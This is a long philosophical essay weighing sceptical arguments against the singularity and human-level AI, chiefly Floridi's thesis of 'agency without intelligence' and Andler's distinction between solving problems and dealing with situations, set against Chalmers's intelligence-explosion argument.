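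1. Nobody can disprove the existence of the teapot.
2. That is no reason to take the teapot seriously, because whoever asserts that it exists has to supply the evidence.
3. Singularitarians can say only that nobody has shown ultraintelligence to be contradictory.
4. So there is no reason to take ultraintelligence seriously.

The whole argument depends on premise 3. Floridi recognises this and makes an exception for anyone who can find something in "our current and foreseeable understanding of computer science" that makes ultraintelligence even remotely plausible.

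Chalmers offers more than the absence of a contradiction, because both of those arguments start from something real, the human brain. Someone who argues from the brain that people could build an equally intelligent system is less like a believer in Russell's teapot than like someone who can see one teapot in orbit and argues that people could put up another. Floridi could object that this evidence comes from biology, but his restriction to computer science seems arbitrary. The existence of a natural example is relevant to whether people will ever build something similar.

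The existence of brains supports the prediction of human-level AI much better than the prediction of superintelligence. Nobody has observed a mind that exceeds ours as far as ours exceeds a mouse's, or a series of minds in which each designs a better one. For the step to superintelligence, Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, which he was unable to establish. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, concludes that the leading philosophical defences do not overcome the case for scepticism, because they assume more growth than they can support. Floridi's demand for evidence is therefore strongest against the steps beyond human-level AI, although he directs it at the whole idea.

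The burden of proof also falls on Floridi. If believers have no evidence, it is reasonable not to believe them, but "it will never happen" is a prediction that needs its own support. People can confidently deny that Russell's teapot exists because they know where teapots come from and that nobody has launched one towards Mars. Floridi would need similar background knowledge about intelligence, but he says we understand very little about how our brains and our own intelligence work.

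### The argument from flight

A colleague in Floridi's department once told him that people should take the singularity very seriously because they had been wrong about impossibility before. The colleague's example was flight:

1. People once thought that flying was impossible, and now it is possible.
2. People once thought that true AI was impossible.
3. So true AI will, or may, become possible.

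Floridi answered that anyone could replace "true AI" with "being immortal" and reach an equally good conclusion. He is right that the argument cannot show that true AI *will* be possible, because it starts from a case where the doubters were wrong and leaves out all the cases where they were right.

The history of flight works a little better as an argument for "may". It shows that people can be wrong when they widely believe something is impossible, which is a reason to examine the grounds for such a belief. People who hoped to fly could point to birds, just as Chalmers can point to brains, but nobody who hopes for immortality can point to an immortal person.

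Floridi himself collects failed predictions to show that experts are unreliable at predicting the future. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be solved within two years. Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, predicted in 1995 that the internet would collapse in 1996. Because Metcalfe was wrong to predict that a technology would fail, his example is as much a warning to confident sceptics as to confident believers.

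### From "we don't know how" to "never"

Floridi's main positive reason for saying "never" is that nobody has any idea how to begin engineering true AI. His comparison with the endless calculation doesn't fit this reason well. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 10⁵⁹ seconds to test every possible 256-bit encryption key, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. We know how many steps this search needs and how long they take, so we can say it will never finish. Nobody has a comparable figure for true AI, because we can't tell how far away something is if we don't know how to build it.

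Chalmers faced a similar objection from Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher who contributed to the 2012 symposium. Aleksander argued that existing AI was far from human intelligence, and that designing something more intelligent than people would require complete knowledge of ourselves. Chalmers replied that this distance might be a reason to doubt that human-level AI would arrive within years, and perhaps within decades, but was little reason to doubt that it would arrive within centuries. He also denied that builders need a full theory of what they build. They could copy a brain by brute force and study the copy afterwards, while machine learning and artificial evolution might reach intelligence by a different route from the human one. The language models of 2026 support him to some extent, since their developers trained them without first understanding how humans think. Floridi does not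 count language models as intelligent, so he would answer that they show only that useful systems need no theory of intelligence.

Floridi has a good record of predicting what AI will not do soon. In 2013 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said that many people in AI expected a computer to be close to passing the Turing test within five years. In the test, a judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Floridi bet that no program would win the gold medal in the Loebner Prize, a Turing test competition, before 16 July 2018, and none did. His 2022 statement that no AI had ever passed the test is now out of date, since language models have passed versions of it. This removes one of his reasons for doubt but does not refute him, because he had already said that passing was necessary for intelligence but not sufficient.

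It is hard to say what would refute Floridi's prediction that true AI will never arrive. In an interview for Scienza in rete, *L'intelligenza artificiale come progetto umano*, he objects that some people who believe in AI hold views too abstract for anyone to prove wrong. A prediction that true AI will arrive *some day* does have this fault, since no amount of waiting disproves it. "Never" should be easier to refute, because a single true AI would be enough. But in Adnkronos' *Floridi sull'AI*, an interview from October 2026, he says that the next systems will be even better, still without any "understanding". If no performance, however good, counts as evidence of intelligence, he needs to say what would, or his own prediction is as hard to refute as the ones he criticises.

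### A 1 per cent chance

Two contributors to the symposium, McDermott and Dennett, thought other subjects deserved more attention than the singularity. McDermott named environmental catastrophe and nuclear war, and Dennett named our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that a subject can be important even if others are more important. If there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, he argued, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now. That would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

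Chalmers considered human-level AI before 2100 more likely than not, so the 1 per cent is a concession to sceptics. He thought so small a chance was enough because, as he said in his 2010 paper, an intelligence explosion could cure all known diseases or end the human race. He admitted that thinking about it in advance might not improve the outcome, but said nobody could judge this without a good deal of thinking first.

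Floridi has heard people at conferences say that it is better to be safe than sorry, and he replies that by the same logic everyone should carry a wooden stake in case they meet a vampire. This reply works against someone who offers no evidence that the danger is real, but not against someone who has reason to put the chance at 1 per cent. Floridi would have to put the chance far below that to reject Chalmers's conclusion on grounds of probability, and he gives no figure in either article. He also thinks the subject distracts people from worse problems, but a hundred people are a small diversion.

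Simeone (2022), in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, finds a similar disagreement between Floridi and Bostrom. On Simeone's reading, Bostrom thinks even an improbable superintelligence is worth planning for, whereas Floridi wants to know that it is plausible before discussing it. Simeone says that for Bostrom "logical possibility is enough". This seems too strong, because Simeone also reports that Bostrom points to an AI field that shows no sign of slowing down. Bostrom and Floridi disagree about both what the evidence shows and how much of it planning requires.

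### Why Floridi also rejects the "AItheists"

Floridi's doubts about true AI might seem to place him among those who say that computers cannot think. He calls these people "AItheists" and says that they are mistaken too. He summarises their reasoning roughly as follows:

1. AI is just computers, and computers are just Turing machines, the mathematical model that Alan Turing used to define what a computer can do.
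2. Turing machines only manipulate symbols, without grasping what they mean.
3. Nothing that only manipulates symbols can think, know or be conscious.
4. So there is no genuine AI, and there are no problems for it to cause.

Floridi objects most to the last step. Machines can change the world without thinking, he argues, and AItheists who treat computers as "electric typewriters" miss how much these machines have already changed privacy, friendship, war and science. He also complains that AItheists keep revising their list of things computers cannot do. He agrees with Turing that the question "Can a machine think?" is too meaningless to deserve discussion.

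AItheists have not always recognised the difference between their view and Floridi's. Searle, whom Floridi counts among them, reviewed one of Floridi's books in 2014 and criticised him for believing in true AI. Floridi replied that he did not believe in it and agreed with much of what Searle said.

The two positions are close. Floridi says that all computers are versions of a Turing machine, and that nobody seems able to explain how an intelligent being could emerge from one. This stops short of saying that it cannot happen. But he also writes that today's machines have zero intelligence, and that adding any number of zeros leaves people where they started. If that comparison is accurate, no improvement to such machines could produce intelligence, which is what AItheists believe. Floridi also appeals to Turing, but if it is meaningless to ask whether a machine can think, it is unclear what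 he is predicting when he says that no machine will ever be intelligent in the full sense.

Other writers do say "cannot". A post on Oxford University Press's blog (2024) argues that attributing thought to a program is a category mistake, like asking what colour a number is, and that no amount of computing power can make a difference. Landgrebe and Smith use "never" in the title of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, but they argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. They say that human intelligence belongs to a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that would run on a computer.

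Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that it is practically impossible with current mathematics. To prove more, they would have to rule out every kind of model not yet invented. He notes that they list three types of logic that computers can handle, and he adds three more, including one that AI researchers at Smith's university had worked on. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. He does not expect one, but if new mathematics could remove the barriers, artificial general intelligence is not logically impossible.

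Rapaport also doubts that builders of AI need a perfect model of the brain. A self-driving car does not have to be perfectly safe to match human drivers, who have accidents too. Similarly, a machine could do what people do without copying how they do it.

### A trilemma about the word "singularity"

In 2023 the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published an objection to the concept of a singularity itself. The objection is a trilemma for people who say that a singularity is likely soon and that humanity should act to make it beneficial, or at least harmless. They must say whether they use the word literally, metaphorically or without any clear meaning, and the paper argues that each option is flawed.

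In the literal sense, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or undefined, as 1/*x* does when *x* is zero. Equations for the centre of a black hole give an infinite density, but such infinities probably exist only in the theory. If the same is true of technology, a literal singularity will probably never occur. This argument comes closest to establishing "never", but only for a singularity in what Chalmers calls the strict sense, which he does not defend as a forecast either.

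In the metaphorical sense, a singularity is a technological change so great that it transforms human life. Critics object that the evidence for accelerating progress fits a curve that eventually levels off just as well as one that keeps climbing. If so, the prediction is unproved. To show that it is false, critics would need evidence that progress will level off, which the trilemma's author thinks is more likely.

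If "singularity" has no clear meaning, the prediction that one will occur is meaningless, and the author recommends abandoning the concept. But the claim that the singularity will never occur would then be meaningless too, since adding "never" to a meaningless sentence does not make it true.

Chalmers's core sense does not fit comfortably into any of these options. The name is a metaphor from mathematics, but the prediction of an intelligence explosion is literal and finite. The trilemma's author replies that Chalmers must still choose, and that if he chooses the metaphor, he faces the objection about growth curves. But Chalmers's case does not rest on such curves. The author also concedes that machines with superhuman intelligence could arrive even if the word "singularity" is nonsense, so Chalmers could give up the word and keep his prediction.

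## Floridi on machines that act without intelligence

Floridi doubts that machines will ever be intelligent in the full sense, but in his 2022 article he predicts that they will perform more and more tasks, some of them beyond human abilities, without thinking at all. He calls this "agency without intelligence". Agency is the capacity to act, and by intelligence he means understanding, intentions, consciousness and other things he believes machines lack. He considers this separation a revolution because people had always assumed that acting intelligently requires being intelligent, according to the abstract of his lecture in Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*.

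Floridi also treats machines' ability to act without intelligence as a reason to dismiss the singularity, but it might be a reason to expect one. If machines can do intellectual work without understanding it, perhaps they can also design better machines without understanding them.

### The dishwasher and the puzzle

In an interview with Public Seminar (2025), Floridi used the example of a dishwasher to explain his thesis. A guest who finds clean dishes in Floridi's house cannot tell whether Floridi or the machine washed them. The two methods have little in common, and nobody concludes from the clean dishes that the dishwasher resembles Floridi. He thinks people should be equally cautious about text. A language model may write as well as a person, but people cannot tell from the quality of the writing how the model produced it.

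Floridi uses a second comparison to describe what happens inside the machine. A person and an AI system sit on opposite sides of a transparent screen and assemble on it a million-piece puzzle of Raphael's *School of Athens*. The person uses the picture, guessing, for example, that a blue piece belongs to the sky. The machine has only the blank backs and finds out over millions of steps which shapes fit together. Anyone watching the picture emerge would think the machine understood it. In Floridi's terms, the machine works with syntax, or how elements combine, while the person works with semantics, or what the elements stand for. He says Searle was right to call computers syntactic engines, and that recent advances have not weakened the point.

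Floridi's dishwasher example does not show that machines lack understanding. If results reveal nothing about the process behind them, good results cannot show whether a machine understands. The puzzle does not show this either, because Floridi stipulates that the pieces are blank on the machine's side. His case that language models lack understanding therefore depends on Searle's claim that something that only manipulates symbols cannot understand them, a claim that Chalmers and others reject.

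### Enveloping

People who act without understanding usually fail, so Floridi has to explain why machines succeed. Much of his answer is that people have adapted the world to machines, which he calls "enveloping". In robotics, an envelope is the space within which a robot can work. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a set of essays on his 2023 book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, applies the idea to the dishwasher. Inside its closed box, a simple mechanism can wash dishes without having to recognise them, as a robot at a sink would.

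Floridi was applying this idea to digital technology by 2011. A driverless car, for example, relies on satellites and road markings, and would struggle on an open track without them. In his 2022 article he argues that while people were speculating about ultraintelligence, they filled the world with sensors, devices and data that suit machines. As a result, a machine needs a great deal of stored data but no intelligence to land an aircraft or find the quickest way to the office.

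The 2023 book distinguishes difficult tasks, which demand skill, from complex ones, which demand a lot of computation. Enveloping makes a task less difficult, often by making it far more complex, and computers handle complexity well. Enveloping works best when the task resembles chess, where the rules determine every possible move, whereas the rules of football only forbid certain actions. In a passage quoted by Syndicate, Floridi says that AI will be the best player on the planet at any activity that people can turn into a game like chess, because it can then generate its own practice data. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero did this by starting from the rules of a game and playing against itself.

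Language models fit this account less easily. Conversation is more like football than chess, and nobody simplified English to suit machines. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, recall that open conversation used to be a standard example of what computers could not do. They also suggest a way to save the idea of enveloping, by comparing the internet to an assembly line, where automation works well because the setting suits it. On that view, people enveloped language by putting so much of it online. But an envelope that contains most of what people have written restricts a machine far less than the inside of a dishwasher does.

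### From artificial companions to language models

Floridi's idea of an agent is older than his work on language models. In 2004 he and Jeff Sanders proposed three conditions, which *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* summarises. An agent must be:

- interactive, so that it acts on its environment and its environment acts on it;
- autonomous, so that it can change its own state;
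- adaptive, so that it can change the rules by which it changes state.

AlphaZero revised its own rules by using the results of its games to change how it chose its moves. A river reshapes its valley but does not revise its own rules in response to what happens. Whether a system meets the conditions also depends on which features an observer takes into account, which Floridi calls the level of abstraction. To someone who sees only the moves, AlphaZero's rules of play change, but a programmer who knows the fixed procedure by which it learns could say that its rules stay the same.

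None of these conditions requires understanding, so a machine can meet them without it. Floridi makes the surprising claim that such agents succeed at tasks for which people need intelligence.

In a 2008 article on artificial companions, Floridi placed such machines in a series of blows to human pride. Copernicus removed people from the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that they are not separate from other animals, and Freud showed that they are not transparent to themselves. After Turing, they are only one of many kinds of agent that process information. Floridi can therefore call AI a revolution even though he compares its intelligence to that of an abacus.

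Floridi applied the thesis to language models in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), soon after the release of ChatGPT. Carrigan's *The unintelligent agency of generative AI* quotes his argument that the models do statistically, by working on the form of texts, what people do by working on the meaning. Floridi thought this explained why the models invented references and struggled with simple mathematics. He also expected them to connect specialised programs into a "confederated AI", as when ChatGPT works with the calculating program Wolfram Alpha. His remark about mathematics is out of date, since AI systems have now proved famous open conjectures. His prediction was a good one, though, as AI agents in 2026 routinely use other programs and work in teams.

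In 2025 Floridi published another paper with the same main title, defending the "multiple realisability of agency". The phrase adapts an idea from the philosophy of mind, where many philosophers think that creatures as physically different as people and octopuses can feel pain. Floridi similarly claims that animals, people, organisations and machines can have agency in different ways. A critic can ask why the same is not true of intelligence. If it is, a machine's unusual way of working does not show that it lacks intelligence. Floridi has to reply that intelligence, unlike agency, requires a grasp of meaning, which brings the argument back to Searle.

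Floridi developed the thesis at length in *La differenza fondamentale* (2025). In the Spanish edition, *Esto no es inteligencia* (Floridi, 2026), he predicts that people will soon use the term "AI" as they use "horsepower", without looking for hooves in an engine. He blames much of the confusion on the habits of describing machines as minds and minds as computers, which reinforce each other.

Generative AI has not changed Floridi's view of the singularity. The book still treats an AI that evolves into ultraintelligence as science fiction. When interviewers asked whether he wanted to update his 2015 criticism, he said the problem had worsened because each new success persuaded people that the singularity was coming. He pointed out that a chess program will keep playing while the building burns down. A language model playing chess, however, will usually advise its opponent to leave if the opponent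 mentions a fire.

In the same conversation, he answered the argument that human beings can produce brains because nature did. Nature also produced the solar system, he said, and nobody can build one of those. But building a solar system would take far more matter and energy than people control, whereas a brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms. The obstacle to building a brain must therefore be ignorance, which may be temporary.

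### The Turing test

In 2022 Floridi could still say that machines were bad at conversation. He wrote that the programs that took the Turing test all failed in the same way, using tricks from the 1960s. He complained that some judges did little better, because they asked questions such as "do you like ice cream?", where any answer is uninformative. He did not lose his own bet on the Loebner Prize, which would have required him to eat a plateful of aubergines, a food he hates.

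Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported a different result. Nearly 300 people, some of them students in San Diego and the rest recruited online, held five-minute text conversations. Each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. Judges who could not tell the difference would choose the machine about half the time. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of cases when the researchers had instructed it to adopt a humanlike persona. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, was chosen as the person in 56 per cent of cases, which was not significantly different from chance. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, was chosen in 23 per cent.

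Five minutes is a short test, but Turing predicted in 1950 that judges would eventually be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after a test of that length, and GPT-4.5 easily met that standard.

Floridi had already argued in 2022 that passing the Turing test is necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. He compared it to a driving test, where someone who fails is not a safe driver but someone who passes may still be an unsafe one. The experiment casts doubt on whether passing is necessary, though it does not show that passing is sufficient. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 scored only 36 per cent. A few lines about how to behave do not make a system more intelligent, so the judges must have been responding partly to style, and an intelligent machine with the wrong style could fail.

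Neither result is much evidence about whether a singularity will occur, because a machine can pass for a student in a short chat without being able to design anything.

### From "no intelligence" to "no explosion"

In his 2022 article, Floridi compares AlphaZero to a pair of knives that sharpen each other. He says that it differs from a human player as a dishwasher differs from a person at the sink, and concludes that people can disregard apocalyptic visions of AI. Together with his remark that adding zeros always leaves zero, this suggests the following argument:

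1. Today's AI systems have no intelligence.
2. Improving them will never give them any.
3. An intelligence explosion requires intelligent machines.
4. So improving these systems will never lead to an intelligence explosion.

Even if the first two premises are true, the third is ambiguous. The one essential job of the machines in Good's argument is to design better machines. They need intelligence in Floridi's sense only if that job requires understanding. The missing premise is that it does, and Floridi does not defend this in the article.

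His own thesis makes it hard to defend. He holds that machines already succeed without understanding at tasks that once seemed to require it, such as playing Go. In an earlier article, which the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes quotes, he wrote that understanding the future of AI means understanding which problems allow success to be detached from intelligence. If designing AI systems is one of those problems, Good's argument needs only agency:

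1. Designing AI systems is a task.
2. Machines will come to do this task better than people, without understanding it.
3. Each machine that does it better will design a successor that does it better still.
4. So the ability to design machines will keep growing, even if no machine ever understands anything.

The difference between the two arguments is easy to express in symbols. Let *i*ₙ be the intelligence, in Floridi's sense, of the *n*th generation of machines, and let *a*ₙ be its ability to design other machines. Floridi could be right about the first quantity while the second grows by a constant factor *r*:

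$$i_n = 0 \ \text{ for every } n, \qquad a_n = a_0\,r^{\,n}, \qquad r > 1$$

Design ability then keeps growing while intelligence stays at zero. The remark about zeros does not help to determine whether *r* would stay above 1.

Chalmers's argument is about *a*ₙ. Because he defines intelligence by behaviour, he would call this series an intelligence explosion even if every machine in it lacked understanding. The version of his argument that relies on a self-amplifying ability, such as programming, doesn't need the word "intelligence". Floridi rightly says that if his opponents define thinking as the ever more effective processing of data, the debate is merely linguistic. But machines that could design far better machines would transform the world whatever people called them, and their lack of understanding would not reduce any danger they posed.

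Floridi could reply that machine design is more like football than chess, because no set of rules determines which research questions are worth asking or what counts as a better machine. This is his most promising defence, and it fits his account of enveloping. If people had to prepare each new problem before a machine could work on it, progress would depend on how fast people could do so.

Much of the work, however, is already in a form that suits machines. Programs are digital, and other programs can test their correctness and speed. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, as one would expect from Floridi's theory. Choosing goals and research questions may be harder to automate, but to conclude that the loop will never close, Floridi would have to show that machines can never make those choices well enough.

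Floridi has other replies, but they are weaker. In 2022 he borrowed a comparison from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who said that climbing a tree is not the first step towards the Moon. The comparison fits AlphaZero, which became better at games but not at building programs. But a system that writes AI software already does part of the job that Good described. Floridi also conjectures in his book that generative AI is inherently fallible, but human engineers are fallible too, and they make progress by testing what they build.

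The preface to Floridi's book comes closest to supplying the missing premise. In it, he describes human intelligence as the limit of artificial agency. If he means this literally, machines could never surpass the people who design them. But the sentence plays on the saying that the sky is the limit, so it may be only a tribute to human ingenuity. That literal reading would also be hard to reconcile with his prediction that machines will do things beyond our abilities.

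### Objections to "agency without intelligence"

Some critics think that what the machines lack is agency. *From AI to Octopi and Back* argues that Floridi and Sanders's conditions for agency are too easy to meet, because an octopus's tentacle is interactive, autonomous and adaptive but is not an agent in its own right.

Barandiaran and Almendros propose stricter conditions, based on theories that tie the mind to a living body. A genuine agent must produce and maintain itself by its own activity, set its own norms or goals, and be the source of its interactions with its environment. They conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third.

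A machine could fail all of these and still take part in an intelligence explosion, because it does not need goals of its own if people ask it to design a successor. In 2024 Barandiaran and Almendros left open whether a system without genuine agency could reliably complete long tasks by itself. The AI agents of 2026 often do this, so either they have become genuine agents or such work does not require genuine agency.

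The same two authors also think Floridi has it backwards, and that language models are better described as "(collective) intelligence without agency". The intelligence is collective because it comes from the people who wrote the training texts. They argue that Floridi fails to justify his claim that the models have no intelligence. One can also describe a human brain as a collection of mindless random processes, but that does not show that people are unintelligent, because what matters is how the processes work together. This is a good reply to the puzzle comparison, which describes the machine only at the level of single pieces.

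*Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* rejects both parts of Floridi's claim that the models act without intelligence. It denies that they lack intelligence, and it would reserve the word "agent" for systems where we can say that something is "up to" them.

This dispute is partly about words. Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli note in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI clearly has a form of intelligence if the word means a capacity for complex behaviour, but that this is much more controversial if the word implies understanding or conscious thought. Nyholm, who debates Floridi in that volume, thinks it is an open question whether AI systems are agents in any philosophically interesting sense, and would rather not include agency in the definition of AI.

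Other critics object that Floridi looks for agency in the wrong place. Carrigan argues that it belongs to the whole arrangement of companies, engineers and software, because ChatGPT is not a free-standing system that improves itself, and firms with billions of dollars at stake constantly monitor and direct it. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, likewise treat agency as emerging from social interactions, not as a property of a single system. They add that companies have an incentive to call their models agents, because doing so can shift blame from the company to the software.

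If they are right, an explosion might take a form that Good did not describe, in which a company uses its AI to build better AI and repeats the process. No machine would have to act alone. The people in charge could still decide to stop, which Chalmers would call a motivational defeater.

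## Andler on solving problems and dealing with situations

Like Floridi, Daniel Andler thinks that machines can achieve a great deal without being intelligent in the way people are. His reason, given in *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine* (Andler, 2023), is that AI researchers mistakenly equate intelligence with solving problems, whereas people and other animals use it to deal with situations. Someone has to identify a problem in a situation before a machine can help. On this account, a machine that solved every problem it was given would still not have human intelligence.

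Andler began as a mathematical logician and later helped to establish cognitive science in France. In *Academic CV*, Andler (2025) calls his position "critical naturalism", meaning that he welcomes the scientific study of the mind but does not treat science as the final authority.

### Mysteries, problems and enigmas

In the book's subtitle, *la double énigme*, "enigma" means something between a problem and a mystery. A problem is a task within our reach, and a mystery is so far beyond our understanding that we cannot imagine explaining it. An enigma stuns us, but we feel we ought to be able to solve it. Andler thinks solving an enigma takes both an answer and an explanation of why we were so baffled.

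He illustrates this with a story about a pregnant dolphin that signals to a researcher that the researcher is pregnant too, which she did not know. The explanation is a chain of causes that starts with the dolphin's echolocation. The story baffles us because of what we assume an animal can detect, understand and communicate.

One of the book's two enigmas is AI. The field's goal is an artificial intelligence equal to ours, and Andler finds that this goal never seems to get closer, although AI keeps improving. He answers that the goal is a chimera, because intelligence, unlike pumping blood, is not a definite function that engineers could give to a mechanism. People overlook this because every intelligent act draws on particular abilities, each of which seems within a machine's reach, and so they conclude that intelligence is the sum of those abilities.

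The other enigma is human intelligence. We readily call some people more intelligent than others, but we struggle to say clearly what we mean. Andler argues that intelligence is a norm we apply to behaviour, not a process in the head. To call someone intelligent is to judge how well she copes with her world. Nobody can measure this the way they measure length, but it is not just a matter of taste either. He compares it to judgements in ethics and aesthetics, which people can discuss with reasons and often agree on.

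Andler dated his introduction August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Many people, including Chalmers, now think AI has come much closer to human intelligence, so they see no enigma to explain. Only someone who already accepts Andler's account of intelligence will agree that the goal is as far away as ever, so the enigma can't be used as evidence for that account.

### How a situation becomes a problem

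In a review of Daniel Andler's *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine*, Boisseau (2024) sets out the book's definitions of a problem and a situation. A problem is unambiguous, and an agent solves it by finding a satisfactory answer. A situation is singular and concrete, and someone has to live through it. It also depends on who that person is, so the same dark house, for example, is one situation for its owner and another for a burglar.

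Renaissance Numérique's interview *Artificial intelligence and human intelligence, with Daniel Andler* (2024) gives the everyday example of deciding whether to invite an old aunt to a family party. Suppose the aunt is 84 and has not spoken to her brother for years, and he will be there. At this stage, the host's question has no correct answer. She remembers how the last party ended and wonders how many more the aunt will see. She may then decide that keeping the brother and sister apart matters most. Now she has a problem to solve, because she must seat twenty guests at three tables with those two at different ones. A computer can do this in an instant, and anyone can check the result.

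The host could have drawn a different problem from the same situation. If she had decided that the aunt would hate the party, she might have looked up trains to visit her the following weekend. She had no rule for deciding which considerations mattered, and even a perfect seating plan wouldn't help if inviting the aunt was a mistake. Andler thinks people show their intelligence mainly in choosing which problem to solve. Others can argue about whether the host chose well, but they can't settle the question with a test.

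Language models can help earlier than this example suggests. If the host asks only whether to invite her aunt, the model's reply will usually include questions about family tensions and the aunt's health, and may suggest a separate visit. That looks like drawing a problem from a situation. Andler could reply that the host had already turned her unease into a question, and that the model has no family or life of its own. Only the first objection bears directly on the singularity, because it concerns whether machines are able to find the right question without help. A machine with no life of its own might still give better advice than a friend.

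### What Andler owes to Dreyfus

Andler came to AI through Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who compared early AI to climbing a tree to reach the Moon. In an interview with Forestier for a French political review, he recalls going to Berkeley to study mathematics and joining Dreyfus's seminar in about 1970. Dreyfus had discovered phenomenology in Paris and was using it to criticise the AI of the day. The seminar led to Dreyfus's book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which Andler later helped translate into French. Andler says the seminar taught him that proving a machine cannot think is much harder than he had supposed, and that common-sense intuitions are not enough.

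Dreyfus also distinguished situations from problems. Andler says he has tried to make the distinction more radical by showing that it is a category mistake to think engineers could give a machine a sense of the situation. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Dealing intelligently with a situation consists in picking out the features that matter.
2. AI specialists offer to model this if someone gives them the relevant features.
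3. Whoever supplies those features has already done the intelligent part, by turning the situation into a problem.
4. So the resulting system solves a problem and does not deal with the situation.

This is a strong objection to the programs that Dreyfus criticised, for which people wrote the rules and chose the facts. It is weaker against neural networks, because they learn from examples which features matter. Andler told Forestier that deep learning, the method behind today's networks, relies on huge numbers of complex correlations that escape human judgement. If so, nobody can have picked them out in advance. Andler could reply that the examples come from people who had already dealt with the situations, but children also learn from other people how to handle situations, and we do not conclude that they never really handle any.

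Andler reasons in the same way about common sense, which AI researchers have been trying to give machines since the 1950s. Part of it consists of facts that people learn mostly in early childhood, and he sees no conceptual reason why a machine could not acquire them. The rest is a sense of situations, which he thinks AI cannot have. In *Intervista a Daniel Andler*, he told Bacaro that he hopes to develop his concept of a situation in more detail than he did in the book.

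### AI's retreats

Andler describes the history of AI as a series of retreats from the founders' aim, a machine that is intelligent in the full sense. In a chapter on the future of AI, Andler and Khamassi (2025), in *IA, quo vadis ?*, list three. Mehdi Khamassi, his co-author, works on robotics and cognitive science. In their account, researchers:

- set aside everything that belongs to inner life, such as consciousness, understanding and emotion;
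- gave up on a synthetic intelligence and settled for an ersatz;
- divided human activity into separate tasks and wrote a program for each.

A synthetic product, such as synthetic vanillin, has the same composition as the natural one, while an ersatz, such as chicory in place of coffee, only does a similar job. In *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine*, Andler brings the number of retreats to five by adding that AI also gave up reflection and its independence from human intelligence.

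Andler and Khamassi call the retreats fruitful because they allowed researchers to build systems that worked. But around the end of the twentieth century, a few researchers revived the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that can take on any task. ChatGPT then made this goal look achievable. Andler told Bacaro that ChatGPT had challenged his long-held view that AI was merely reactive.

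By 2026 researchers have largely stopped writing a separate program for each task, since the same general-purpose models prove theorems, write software and steer simulated robots. But they have not gone back to copying the human mind, so Andler can still say that they have built a more versatile ersatz.

### His verdicts on general AI and superintelligence

Andler's boldest claim, made in the book's introduction, is that only a human being can have intelligence in the human sense, so trying to give it to a machine is pointless. He also calls the concept of a machine with true autonomy, of the kind people have, unintelligible.

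Andler leaves slightly more room for machines that match people without resembling them. At the World Policy Conference in November 2023, he dismissed the promise that human-level intelligence is within reach as "completely idle" (Andler, 2023). But one of his reasons was that he could not see how AI "as presently conceived" could do anything except solve problems. This leaves open what a differently conceived AI might do.

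He returned to the subject on 17 October 2025 at the Collège de France, a research institution in Paris. The programme (Collège de France, 2025) gives his title as a question, whether AGI is a mirage or a "faux raccord", a film term for two shots that do not match. In his abstract, Andler takes AGI to mean a system that could replace a human in any cognitive process. He says it is an illusion to expect AI to approach this goal by solving more and more problems.

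In the Renaissance Numérique interview, Andler adds that no substitute can replace the original in every case. Autopilots can land aircraft, but he does not expect them to replace captains, because sooner or later something happens that the designers did not foresee. He calls this an empirical lesson and doubts that anyone can find a counterexample. Even if he is right, an AI does not have to be a perfect substitute for an engineer to design a better AI.

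In the same interview, Andler calls superintelligence a belief born of science fiction. Boisseau reports that Andler is perplexed about whether it could ever become real. One heading in Andler's book refers to a double limit that superintelligence, and therefore AI, will "sans doute" never cross. The phrase literally means "without doubt" but is used to mean "probably", so even here he does not claim certainty.

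Andler's chapter with Khamassi distinguishes three meanings of AGI. The most modest comes from a 2023 article by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, two AI experts who argued that AGI had already arrived. They required competence at almost any informational task that people can do, if someone can state the task in ordinary language and grade the result. Inviting the aunt fails the grading requirement, because nobody can score the host's decision. A more demanding definition requires a machine to do everything human intelligence can do, and the most demanding requires its intelligence to be like ours.

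Andler and Khamassi also describe a possibility that fits none of these definitions. AI might become "surpuissante", or overpowered, and greatly surpass today's systems without ever passing through the human level. People would recognise it because it would give correct answers that they could not have found themselves, by means they could not explain. Andler and Khamassi think such systems could appear within years or decades, but they consider it exaggerated to fear that these systems would be truly superhuman and would enslave or exterminate humanity.

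Andler and Khamassi base part of this judgement on autonomy. An "autonomous" submarine plans its own route to a wreck that its operator chose. They argue that an AI would seem to be a real danger by itself only if it set its own ultimate goals, and they find it hard to say what that would mean.

They do think machines need some freedom to learn, and they illustrate this with evolutionary robotics, where researchers keep the most successful robots' programs, vary them and test them again. In their example, the exit of a large maze lies to the north, but the only route begins with a long stretch to the south. If the researchers reward robots only for getting closer to the exit, they penalise those that set off the right way. If they also reward new paths, some robots go far enough south to find the way round. People still define success in this case, even though they don't choose which paths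 the robots explore.

An intelligence explosion might need no more autonomy than this, because people could supply the goal.

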